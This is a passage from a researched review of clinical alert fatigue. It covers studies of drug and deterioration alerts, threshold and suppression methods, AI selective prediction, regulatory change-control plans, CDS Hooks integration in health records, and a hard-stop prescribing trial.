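Because the definition counts appropriate responses, correctly rejecting an alert is not treated as a problem. The fall must be sustained, which excludes a bad fortnight during a winter outbreak, and it must be measured from a baseline, which excludes alerts that never worked. Overload and learned discounting could both cause such a fall, so a hospital would need the comparisons described earlier to tell them apart. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If staff override all types at similarly high rates, general fatigue is more likely, whereas a problem with one type points to misjudgement or to the design of that alert. They cite a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate.

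Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical, and it still needs testing. It would also be expensive, because someone would have to review charts every month. Many hospitals have no usable baseline because their staff have been clicking through alerts for a decade or more. A study that began now might find no decline because responses had already fallen as far as they would.

### Workload, repeats and habit

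Ancker and colleagues came closer than most researchers to separating the explanations. They used EHR records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

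If overload caused alert fatigue, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the amount of work, measured by a clinician's patients and visits per year. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder, which would lower an acceptance rate of 20 percent to 14 percent. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts had already gone to the same clinician about the same patient that year. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10 percent drop in acceptance.

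These results fit overload from too many messages at once, but they also fit the other explanations. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88 percent of its repeats. They may have stopped reading it, or already made up their minds about that patient. Ancker and colleagues had no reviewers to judge over a million alerts, so they could not distinguish a lapse from a settled decision. They also used averages for each clinician, which cannot show whether the same person accepts fewer alerts on a busy afternoon. Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, possibly because their patients differed in some unmeasured way.

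The study also tested for desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote a definition of alert fatigue as this kind of decline. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from their launch and saw responses peak early and then fall for only one. It concerned flu vaccination for people over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already received thousands of others a year. In an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, the response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial did decline, from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

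*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022), a larger and more recent study from Singapore, tracked one new alert for 20 months from its introduction in March 2017. The alert prompted physicians to consider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since catheters left in too long cause infections. It appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 physicians, who dismissed it 91.2 percent of the time. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds by their sixtieth. They dismissed 13 percent of alerts in under a second, which is hardly long enough to read one.

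To test whether dismissing had become a habit, Wang and colleagues gave each physician a habit strength, H, that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if she acted on it, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, one dismissal raises H to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and ten in a row bring it to about 0.65. Acting on an alert lowers H. The analysis compared each physician with herself at other times so that a consistent tendency to dismiss alerts would not distort the result. An increase of one standard deviation in habit strength raised the odds of dismissing the next alert by 64 to 81 percent, depending on α. Interns and senior specialists showed similar patterns.

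This is good evidence that physicians came to handle the alert quickly and routinely, but weaker evidence that they handled it badly. A familiar message takes less time to read. The alert also returned every time a physician reopened the record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. A doctor who closed it nine times while busy with something else, then dealt with the catheter on the tenth, would have an override rate of 90 percent even though the patient got the review. Because an unresolved case keeps producing alerts, one dismissal could also predict the next without any habit. Wang and colleagues did not have reviewers judge which dismissals were wrong, so the study cannot show whether appropriate responses declined, as Ray and colleagues would need it to.

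### What clinicians do to cope

Interviews can reveal what alert logs do not record. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Sometimes the doctors did not notice an alert. More often they recognized it from its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading further. One compared the job to "whack-a-mole". The alerts they found most tiring were those that took real effort to interpret.

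The quick dismissals that researchers often count as fatigue did not always feel like fatigue to the doctors. Some saw them as an efficient way to get through the day, and Newton and colleagues suggest that they may even protect against burnout. A doctor could also close an alert at once and still find it useful as a nudge. These shortcuts became risky when two alerts looked alike, as allergy and interaction warnings often did. One doctor described becoming more careful after a mistake, then less careful again once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

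The doctors complained about irrelevant alerts, repeated alerts and several alerts arriving together, on top of pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages. They rarely blamed the total number of alerts. New doctors watched their colleagues click past alerts and concluded that alerts were a nuisance. When a message went to a whole team, each member could assume that another would deal with it. None of this would appear in a count of alerts per doctor. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about fatigue directly as well as analysing the logs.

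General practitioners (GPs) describe similar pressures in much shorter appointments. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies from five countries and found that GPs valued prompts as reassurance that they had not missed anything important. But they also said that there were too many prompts, that some might be inaccurate, and that prompts interrupted their conversations with patients. Consultations were too short to deal with many of the prompts, so GPs left some unanswered. Ignoring a prompt could leave GPs wondering whether they had made a mistake, and override rates do not measure this doubt.

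For nurses, the burden often comes from monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of devices that continuously measure pulse, breathing and other vital signs, which nurses on general wards otherwise check every four to six hours. The devices helped staff recognize deterioration earlier, but nurses also had to deal with alarm overload, parallel documentation and the work of introducing the devices. A nurse who gets too many alarms might ignore or disable some of them. Disabling an alarm is arguably worse than ignoring it, because the alarm can no longer warn anybody and leaves no override to count.

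Monitor alarms and EHR alerts may both wear people out, but evidence about one does not fully apply to the other. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for measuring them separately. For example, when a loose sensor sets off a monitor, the nurse goes to the bedside to check, whereas a prescribing alert is usually meant to make a doctor reconsider an order.

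### How little of the evidence concerns AI

Most of this research is about alerts that follow fixed rules. The drug alerts compared a prescription with a list, the New York reminders depended on age, sex, diagnosis and timing, and the Singapore alert checked how long a catheter had been in place. As far as Newton and colleagues could tell, none of the 20 junior doctors used AI alerts. An earlier review by the same group, *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (2025), covered 67 studies of how hospital staff use decision support tools over time. Forty-five evaluated systems based on rules or guidelines, and only 13 evaluated AI.

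Fatigue could take a different form with AI. A risk score is harder to check than an allergy warning, so it could require more of the effort that the junior doctors found tiring. Newton and colleagues suggest that if the alerts were usually right, hurried clinicians might accept them automatically instead of dismissing them.

*Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System*, one of the few long-term studies of an AI alarm, examines a radar sensor that warns staff when a patient is getting out of bed. Staff rated the system in 2021, while the hospital was choosing a product, and again in 2024 after long use. Their ratings of its usefulness, reliability and benefit to patients changed by no more than about eight percentage points, but staff became noticeably more critical of its false alarms and the burden it placed on them. The surveys provide no baseline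 for measuring a decline in responses, because they recorded opinions rather than how often staff went to the bedside when the alarm sounded, and the first survey came before the system was in routine use.

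## Adjusting thresholds and filtering alerts

A hospital can reduce alerts by raising the alert threshold or by filtering out some that cross it. Both usually remove some true alerts. The hospital accepts this in the hope that staff will respond better to the rest, so the result depends on how much better they respond.

### When fewer alerts help more patients

On the surgical unit where 40 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, setting A produces 32 true alerts and setting B produces 24, but B could still lead to more action. Suppose staff act on 40 percent of true alerts under A, where three of every four alerts are false, and on 70 percent under B. With these invented response rates, they would act on about 13 true alerts under A and 17 under B.

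| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 32 | 24 |
| Share that staff act on (invented) | 40% | 70% |
| True cases acted on | about 13 | about 17 |
| True alerts ignored | about 19 | about 7 |
| Deteriorating patients with no alert | 8 | 16 |

Setting B now leads to action for about four more patients than A, even though twice as many patients trigger no alert under B. But if staff responded a little better under A, acting on 60 percent of its true alerts, they would reach about 19 patients, compared with 17 under B.

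Since A sends a third more true alerts than B, staff will act on more true alerts under B only if their response rate is more than a third higher. If they act on 40 percent under A, they would need to act on more than 53 percent under B. If they already act on 75 percent under A, acting on every true alert under B would only match A.

A hospital can estimate the loss of sensitivity from past records, but it can only guess at the response rate until it has made the change and reviewed some charts. The response may also improve slowly, because a nurse who stopped believing sepsis alerts months ago has no way of knowing that the PPV rose last week. The comparison treats all cases as equally worth catching, but the eight patients who trigger an alert only under A have lower scores, possibly because they are at an earlier stage of illness, when treatment might help most.

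### Ways to send fewer alerts

An adaptive threshold changes under a stated rule, based on the ward, patient, workload or observed results. Other methods keep the threshold fixed and control which alerts reach the clinician or how they appear.

| Method | Input | Rule | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward-specific threshold | Risk score and ward | Alert at or above that ward's threshold | More alerts on some wards, fewer on others | A transfer can stop a patient's alerts although the risk is the same |
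| Daily alert limit | Risk scores and available staff time | Alert for the highest scores until the limit is reached | No more alerts than staff can answer | The threshold is highest on the days when most patients are ill |
| Repeat suppression | Score and time since the patient's last alert | Send no second alert for a set period | Fewer repeats | An early false alert mutes a later true one |
| Severity tiers | Score or urgency of the finding | Interrupt for the top tier and display the rest | Fewer interruptions | Nobody looks at the display |
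| Patient-specific filter | The alert and the patient's history | Drop the alert if the record suggests it does not apply | Fewer irrelevant alerts | The record is wrong or incomplete |
| Override prediction | Past responses to similar alerts | Drop alerts that clinicians will probably override | Fewer overrides | The model copies clinicians' mistakes |
| Selective prediction | The AI's confidence in its output | Withhold the output when confidence is low | A prediction, or a notice that there is none | Clinicians read the missing prediction as a "no" |

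*A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a design for patients recovering from heart surgery. Each unit would set its own threshold for active alerts and a limit on their number. Less urgent findings would appear only when a clinician opened the patient's dashboard, and clinicians could mute repeats of the same finding for a set time. The design is a proposal that no clinical site uses, so it offers no evidence that the methods work.

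Under the C / (C + B) rule, wards should have different thresholds only if the benefit of a true alert or the harm of a false one differs between them. Higher rates of deterioration on some wards don't justify different thresholds, because a calibrated score already reflects them, and a patient with a 15 percent risk has the same risk on any ward. On a general ward, where a nurse may not see the patient for hours, a true alert might do nine times as much good as a false one does harm, which gives a threshold of 10 percent. In an intensive care unit (ICU), where nurses watch patients continuously, the ratio might be three to one, which gives a threshold of 25 percent.

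A ward may also need its own threshold because the model is badly calibrated for its patients, but poor calibration is hard to detect on a small ward. If only four of the ward's patients deteriorate in a year, one extra missed case lowers the measured sensitivity by 25 percentage points.

A daily limit is instead based on how much time staff have. If a ward can spare two hours a day for alerts and each takes ten minutes, it can handle twelve. The twelfth-highest score might be 0.15 on a quiet day and 0.45 during a winter outbreak, so a patient scoring 0.40 would trigger an alert on the quiet day but not during the outbreak. The day's highest scores also can't be known at 9 a.m., so if the system sends the first twelve alerts, patients who get worse in the evening may trigger none. Producing a ranked list at fixed times avoids this but delays alerts about urgent cases.

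In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), hospital executives recommend considering capacity before a tool goes live. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care wants a hospital to calculate, for example, how many more cardiologists it would need if software read every echocardiogram. Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia built an AI tool that searches the past year's MRI scans for neurological conditions, and it found more possible cases than the team could follow up. These concerns support adding staff or choosing a different tool as much as limiting alerts, and none of the executives described testing a daily limit.

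Tuttle and colleagues' simulation on past records suggested that muting repeat alerts for eight hours can silence the system just before sepsis begins. A hospital could lift the mute when a patient's score rises by a set amount, such as 0.15. If a patient triggered an alert at 8 p.m. with a score of 0.26 and the score reached 0.55 at 1 a.m., this rule would allow a second alert that a plain eight-hour mute would block.

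Severity tiers keep the information available, but someone has to look for it. If alerts on the night ward interrupted the physician only for scores of 0.40 or more, and lower scores down to 0.25 appeared as coloured numbers in a list, the 2:10 a.m. score for the man with the failed epidural would not interrupt her. She would see it only if she opened the list.

### Filtering drug alerts in live care

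The best evidence that more selective alerts can change what clinicians do comes from fixed-rule drug warnings in Dutch ICUs. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for a trial whose results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2024. The existing alerts came from a national database built for outpatients. ICU patients are more vulnerable to some drug interactions, but staff can manage others safely because they monitor patients continuously. According to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, ICU clinicians override about 90 percent of interaction alerts, and about 84 percent of those overrides seem appropriate.

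A panel of intensive care physicians and hospital pharmacists judged which drug interactions mattered in an ICU. An interaction mattered if doctors should always avoid the combination or if it required monitoring beyond the ICU's normal routine. The researchers then switched off alerts for the interactions the panel had judged unimportant and kept the rest.

Nine ICUs took part in a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually gets the intervention, in random order. One unit was due to switch to the new alerts each month, so researchers could compare units that had switched with those still waiting. In its first month after switching, a unit could ask to add or remove an alert if its patients differed from those in other units.

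Among the trial's 9,887 patients, those treated before the switch received an average of 35.6 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 26.2 for those treated after it. The raw reduction was about 26 percent, or 12 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 18 percent) after adjusting for differences between units and patients. The review also reports shorter ICU stays and more appropriate monitoring of patients who received a high-risk combination.

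This is strong evidence for a short, well-chosen list of alerts, but weaker evidence for simply removing alerts. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the trial gave their doctors more alerts. Every unit also got training and two reports comparing its use of risky combinations with the other units', either of which could have changed prescribing. The main outcome counted high-risk combinations that patients received, not injuries, and it cannot show whether switching off an alert led to harm. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the team has published its lists of high-risk and low-risk combinations for other ICUs to use.

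Gunma University Hospital in Japan used its physicians' opinions to choose which alerts to remove. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the hospital's 615 physicians and dentists, of whom 154 replied. Among those who prescribed, 76 percent found the alerts useful, 81 percent thought there were too many, and 55 percent sometimes dismissed them without checking the content. Respondents also named the alerts they found most troublesome. The hospital then removed two interruptive alerts that it considered low-risk to remove. One identified a medicine as a "powerful drug" and required no action. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with seven or more drugs, a government measure to discourage excessive prescribing. Together, the two alerts had interrupted physicians about 13,000 times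 a month.

After the removal, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.0096), although the study's abstract says that prescribing did not change significantly. Prescribing of powerful drugs, however, began to decline. The researchers observed no harm to patients, and the rise in long prescriptions may not matter much. But it suggests that an alert can influence prescribing even when physicians dislike it.

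The dates are also puzzling, because the analysis places the removal in January 2022, but the survey that supposedly prompted it took place in February. The analysis followed prescriptions that would have triggered the two removed alerts, so it cannot show whether physicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the benefit that would justify the loss of information.

### Using a patient's history as a filter

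A patient-specific filter could remove far more alerts than Gunma did, if the patient's record reliably shows what is safe. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts sent to prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023, which concerned 9,111 patients. Clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of the alerts. The prescribed drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7 percent of them. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

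In 70 percent of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52 percent, they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52 to 70 percent of the alerts safely, because they presume these patients had tolerated the drug. They did not switch on such a filter, so nobody knows how it would perform in practice.

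The lower figure, 52 percent, is safer to work from because the higher one also includes patients who received the drug only before someone recorded an allergy. For some of them, that earlier dose may have caused the recorded reaction, and a filter would then remove the alert because of the dose that made it necessary. Even the lower figure doesn't show whether patients were well after receiving the drug again, so a working filter would need to check for signs of a reaction, such as a dose of adrenaline or a new allergy entry soon after the drug.

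### When the AI withholds its prediction

Selective prediction filters the AI's output by withholding low-confidence predictions and leaving those decisions to the clinician. Researchers usually test this by simulation. They collect clinicians' unaided decisions and the AI's predictions for the same cases, then combine the two, assuming that clinicians decide the same way when a prediction is withheld as when they have no AI.

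*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in an online experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or a combination of these. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

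Each participant handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The study randomly assigned 125 participants to see all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These participants first had to acknowledge that the message did not mean the patient lacked the condition. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI withheld, or would have withheld, its prediction.

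| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians performed worse when they saw wrong predictions, and withholding those predictions partly reversed the decline. Accuracy was still seven percentage points lower than without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. When predictions were withheld, clinicians gave unneeded treatment about as often as they did without AI. But they failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than without AI, and about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

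Clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. False negatives barely rose among the 78 participants who had used clinical decision support before, but rose by 13 percentage points among the rest. Experience might help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test such differences properly.

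The experiment gave selective prediction an unrealistic advantage. The researchers already knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. About 11 percent of the predictions they withheld were correct. A hospital would have to use the model's confidence to decide which predictions to withhold, so clinicians would still see some wrong ones. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the later errors, and clinicians might take more care with real patients than in a 20-minute survey.

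Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study received a warning when the AI had withheld something. Pylarinou and colleagues' design would suppress a weakly supported prediction rather than present it as a low-confidence alert. If the clinician sees no notice of this, she cannot distinguish a patient the AI classified as safe from one it could not assess. Jabbour and colleagues did not test withholding without a warning.

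### Learning from overrides

A model trained on override records to suppress alerts that clinicians are likely to override could also suppress important warnings. At the hospital in Birmingham, clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of alerts, so a model could reach that accuracy by predicting an override every time. It would then suppress every alert, including the warnings about life-threatening reactions, which clinicians overrode 98.5 percent of the time.

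The reasons clinicians select when they override an alert may not help the model much. Physicians told Masud and colleagues that they often expected the alert before it appeared and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

The earlier example of ward B shows how a model could make such mistakes permanent. Staff there overrode 180 of 200 alerts, but 40 of the 180 concerned patients who needed action. Suppose a model trained on these overrides suppresses 150 of the alerts that staff would have overridden, and the 40 mistaken overrides are spread evenly across the 180. The ward then gets 50 alerts a month and overrides 30, so its override rate falls from 90 to 60 percent. A manager would probably call this a success, although about 33 patients who needed action no longer trigger an alert.

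Once the model suppresses correct alerts, staff can no longer fix the mistake by changing how they respond. A suppressed alert also leaves no override for a reviewer to check against the chart, as an ignored alert did. If the hospital retrains the model on the new log, the data will contain only the alerts that the old model let through, and the model's errors will be harder to find.

Learning from patients' outcomes avoids the problem of careless overrides but can make correct alerts look false. If an alert is correct and the physician treats the patient in time to prevent deterioration, the record shows a high score followed by no deterioration, just as it would after a false alert.

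Under setting A, 32 of 128 alerts are true, for a PPV of 25 percent. If staff act on 13 of the 32 and treatment prevents deterioration in eight, the records will show deterioration after only 24 alerts, and the PPV will appear to be 19 percent. If staff act on 70 percent of the true alerts and treatment works equally often, the apparent PPV falls to about 14 percent. The model's apparent PPV thus falls as staff prevent more deterioration. An adaptive rule that aims for a PPV of 25 percent would raise the threshold in response, and staff would lose some of the warnings that had helped them.

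For some conditions, the opposite error can occur, and a false alert is counted as true. If the definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and antibiotics, a clinician who responds to an alert by ordering both makes the alert more likely to count as true. Reviewers can avoid much of this error by judging whether the patient needed action based only on what the chart contained when the alert appeared. Their judgement is slower and less consistent than an automatic label, but it does not depend on whether the treatment worked.

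### Safeguards for automatic changes

A hospital can limit the damage from these errors by restricting what the software may change without a person's approval. On the night ward, a written rule might let the software move the threshold of 0.25 by up to 0.02 a month, within a range of 0.20 to 0.30. The monthly limit slows the drift that a feedback loop can cause through many small changes in the same direction, each of which seems reasonable. The range stops the drift even if nobody notices it.

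Some alerts should be exempt from suppression, regardless of how clinicians have responded to them before. Examples are alerts for a drug that has caused the patient a life-threatening reaction, or for a very high risk score. Such exemptions need not leave many alerts in place. In Birmingham, anaphylaxis was listed as a reaction in about 1,900 of the overridden alerts in 2023, or roughly five a day in a hospital with 1,306 beds. The hospital could keep all of these and still remove most of its allergy alerts. For drug interactions, an expert list like the one from the Dutch trial could identify which alerts to exempt.

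The system should also log each alert it suppresses, with the score, the threshold in force and the rule responsible. Pylarinou and colleagues plan such a log so that staff can review suppressed events later. The log is of little use unless someone reads the charts of a large enough sample of the patients whose alerts were suppressed. Suppose a filter suppresses 1,000 alerts a month, of which 20 (2 percent) are true. A reviewer who checks 50 charts at random has about a 36 percent chance of finding none of the 20. With 150 charts, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

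Reviewing 150 charts a month is a lot of work, so a hospital might take more of its sample from the suppressed alerts with the highest scores, where missed cases are most likely. It should still check some at random, because a badly calibrated model can give a sick patient a low score. It could also deliver a small random share of the alerts it would normally suppress, to learn how clinicians respond to them now. This adds some interruptions but provides evidence that isn't in the log.

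A named clinician should approve any change beyond the preset limits. The approval should state the reason for the change, how many alerts it is expected to add or remove, and a date for checking the result. The clinician also needs authority to restore the old threshold immediately. A committee can advise, but staff who notice a problem outside working hours need to know whom to call.

### Threshold changes after a device is approved

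If the software is a medical device, regulators may limit how its manufacturer can change a threshold after approval. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission to the FDA. The manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions by getting a predetermined change control plan authorized with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them. The 2024 edition, which it replaced, covers both automatic changes and those that need human action.

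A change plan for alerts would let a manufacturer request permission in advance to move a threshold between stated limits, if each change passed a specified test. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The label must disclose the plan and describe changes made under it, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, so a hospital should be able to find out that its alerts have changed. An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorized change plans but not yet any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reports.

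The European Union takes a similar approach under two sets of law, its medical device regulations and the AI Act. According to official guidance summarized by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a change is neither a "substantial modification" under the AI Act nor a change to the certified device under the device regulations if the manufacturer specifies it in advance and the original conformity assessment covers it. The law firm Bird & Bird adds that the manufacturer must include the planned change in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. For an unplanned change, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* explains that the manufacturer must apply a separate test under each law, because a change can be substantial under one and not the other. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for medical devices, which were due to begin in August 2027.

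These rules mainly concern manufacturers. A hospital that switches to another threshold within the range an approved device offers is probably using the device as intended, not modifying it. When a hospital builds its own unregulated risk score, its own written rule may be the only limit on how far the threshold can move.

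## Placing AI advice in the health record

An alert that passes every threshold and filter still has to reach someone who can act on it in time. Many AI tools run outside the EHR, so they need an agreed way to exchange patient data and advice with it. HL7, which sets technical standards for health data, publishes an open standard for this exchange called *CDS Hooks*. The current version is 2.0.1, and HL7 is preparing version 3.0.0.

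### From an event to a card

A hook is a named point in a clinician's work, such as opening a patient's record or signing an order. An AI tool, which the standard calls a service, registers for the hooks it needs and lists the data it wants. If the night ward's deterioration model worked this way, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The physician opens the man's record, which triggers a hook called patient-view. The EHR then calls each service registered for that hook.
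2. The EHR sends the service identifiers for the physician, the patient and the admission. It can also send data the service asked for in advance, such as the latest vital signs and blood tests, or a short-lived access token that lets the service look up what the physician is allowed to see.
3. The model calculates the score of 0.31. HL7 recommends a response time of about half a second.
4. The service returns a card. Each card has a summary of under 140 characters, a source, and an urgency level of info, warning or critical. It can also carry suggested actions, links and a list of reasons for overriding it.
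5. The EHR decides whether and how to display the card.
6. If the physician accepts a suggestion or overrides the card, the EHR can report this back to the service, along with her reason.

The content of the response determines how much authority the software has. A card that only gives information is advisory, or A1 on Liu and Liu's scale. A suggestion that creates an order when the physician clicks it is closer to A2. The standard also allows "system actions", which the EHR may apply without showing them to anyone. A hospital that turns these on crosses the delegation boundary into A3.

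Small technical choices also affect how easily a clinician can disagree. Selecting a suggestion selects every action inside it. If the service puts blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics into one suggestion, a physician who wants only the two tests cannot accept it as it stands. If each were a separate suggestion, she could select just the tests. The service can also mark a suggestion as recommended, and the EHR may then preselect it, so a physician who disagrees has to notice and undo the selection.

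Because the EHR controls the display, the same card could appear as a coloured line in one hospital and a pop-up in another. A vendor would learn little about how clinicians respond to the pop-up by testing the coloured line.

### Where the exchange breaks down

| Fault | Example | What the physician may see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The service takes ten seconds to reply | A frozen screen, or no card if the EHR stops waiting |
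| No data | The service cannot retrieve the vital signs | No card, as if the risk were low |
| Incomplete data | The model treats a missing lactate result as normal | A score that is too low |
| Wrong trigger | She opens the record only to check a dose | An interruption she closes at once |
| Stale advice | A card from 2:10 a.m. is still there at 6 a.m. | A score that no longer applies |
| Several services | Two tools respond to the same hook | Two cards that may conflict |

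Missing data is especially risky because physicians can mistake the absence of advice for reassurance. A service with no advice returns an empty list of cards, while one that cannot get the data it needs must return an error. The EHR can distinguish these responses, but the physician sees no difference unless the screen shows a notice such as "No score: vital signs unavailable". Clinicians face the same problem when an AI withholds an uncertain prediction without notifying them.

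The standard also distinguishes between data that do not exist and data the EHR did not supply. If the man has never had a lactate test, the EHR sends an empty value. If the connection to the laboratory system has failed, the EHR leaves the item out, and the service is supposed to look for the result itself. A service that handles both cases the same way could miss an abnormal result already in the record.

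A hook usually represents something a user is doing in the EHR, so hooks suit prescribing advice better than warnings of deterioration. The man's score crosses the threshold at 2:10 a.m., when the nurse enters his readings. A card tied to patient-view would not appear until someone opened his record, perhaps hours later. The hospital could define a new hook for the entry of vital signs, but the card would normally appear on the nurse's screen. To reach a physician on another floor, the hospital would also need to send a pager or phone message.

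HL7 recommends that the EHR remove old cards when a new event triggers the same service, and it has asked developers for advice on balancing speed against the risk of outdated guidance. The standard does not specify how to handle conflicting cards from several services.

The feedback is also incomplete, because the EHR reports nothing when a clinician neither accepts nor dismisses a card. Suppose a service sends 100 cards, and clinicians accept 10 and dismiss 30. The developer receives 40 reports and cannot tell from them whether clinicians ignored the other 60 cards or the EHR never displayed them. Staff would need the hospital's own display logs to find out.

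### How forcefully to interrupt

Wrong advice is easy to ignore on a passive display, takes up a clinician's time in an interruptive alert, and can delay treatment in a hard stop.

Alruwaili and colleagues recommend interruptive alerts only for severe events that the system identifies with high specificity. Few sepsis alerts are reliable enough to clearly meet that standard. Hard stops need even stronger justification, as a trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals shows.

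*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which Strom and colleagues had published in 2010. The trial concerned prescriptions of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who prescribed the drugs together, as was already the practice. In the other group, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician called the pharmacy or recorded that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

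The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2 percent of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5 percent of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered an alert. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who got the alert were 88 percent less likely to reorder, but this figure is a reduction in adjusted odds. The unadjusted reorder rate was about half as high in the hard-stop group, at 42.8 percent compared with 86.5 percent in the control group.

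An ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because of four treatment problems in the hard-stop group. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm. The same board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert, because it was so sure the alert would work.

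The ten-minute measure could not distinguish avoiding a dangerous combination from delaying a necessary drug, since both would count as desired responses. It also disadvantaged the pharmacists, because a call that changed the prescription half an hour later would not count. Nobody reviewed the charts of patients who went on to receive both drugs, so the trial cannot show whether the alert prevented more harm than it risked.

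The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. When a clinician ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, the alert directed them to stop the antibiotic and did not mention that a patient might urgently need warfarin as well.

The alert's effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end. Ray and colleagues might count this decline as alert fatigue, but only if the responses that were lost had been appropriate.

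### Who should receive the advice, and when

Sending an alert to someone else may work better than making it harder to dismiss. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on how the design of medication alerts affects whether prescribers accept the advice. They excluded hard stops to study what prescribers chose freely.

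The review defined acceptance as a change to the prescription, but researchers measured it in two ways. Some counted clicks inside the alert. Others also searched the chart for later changes, such as a lower dose ordered after the doctor closed the alert. Three studies used both methods, and the chart search gave higher acceptance rates each time: 41 percent rather than 26, 66 rather than 40, and 47 rather than 18. But the chart search can overstate acceptance, because some doctors would have made the change without an alert.

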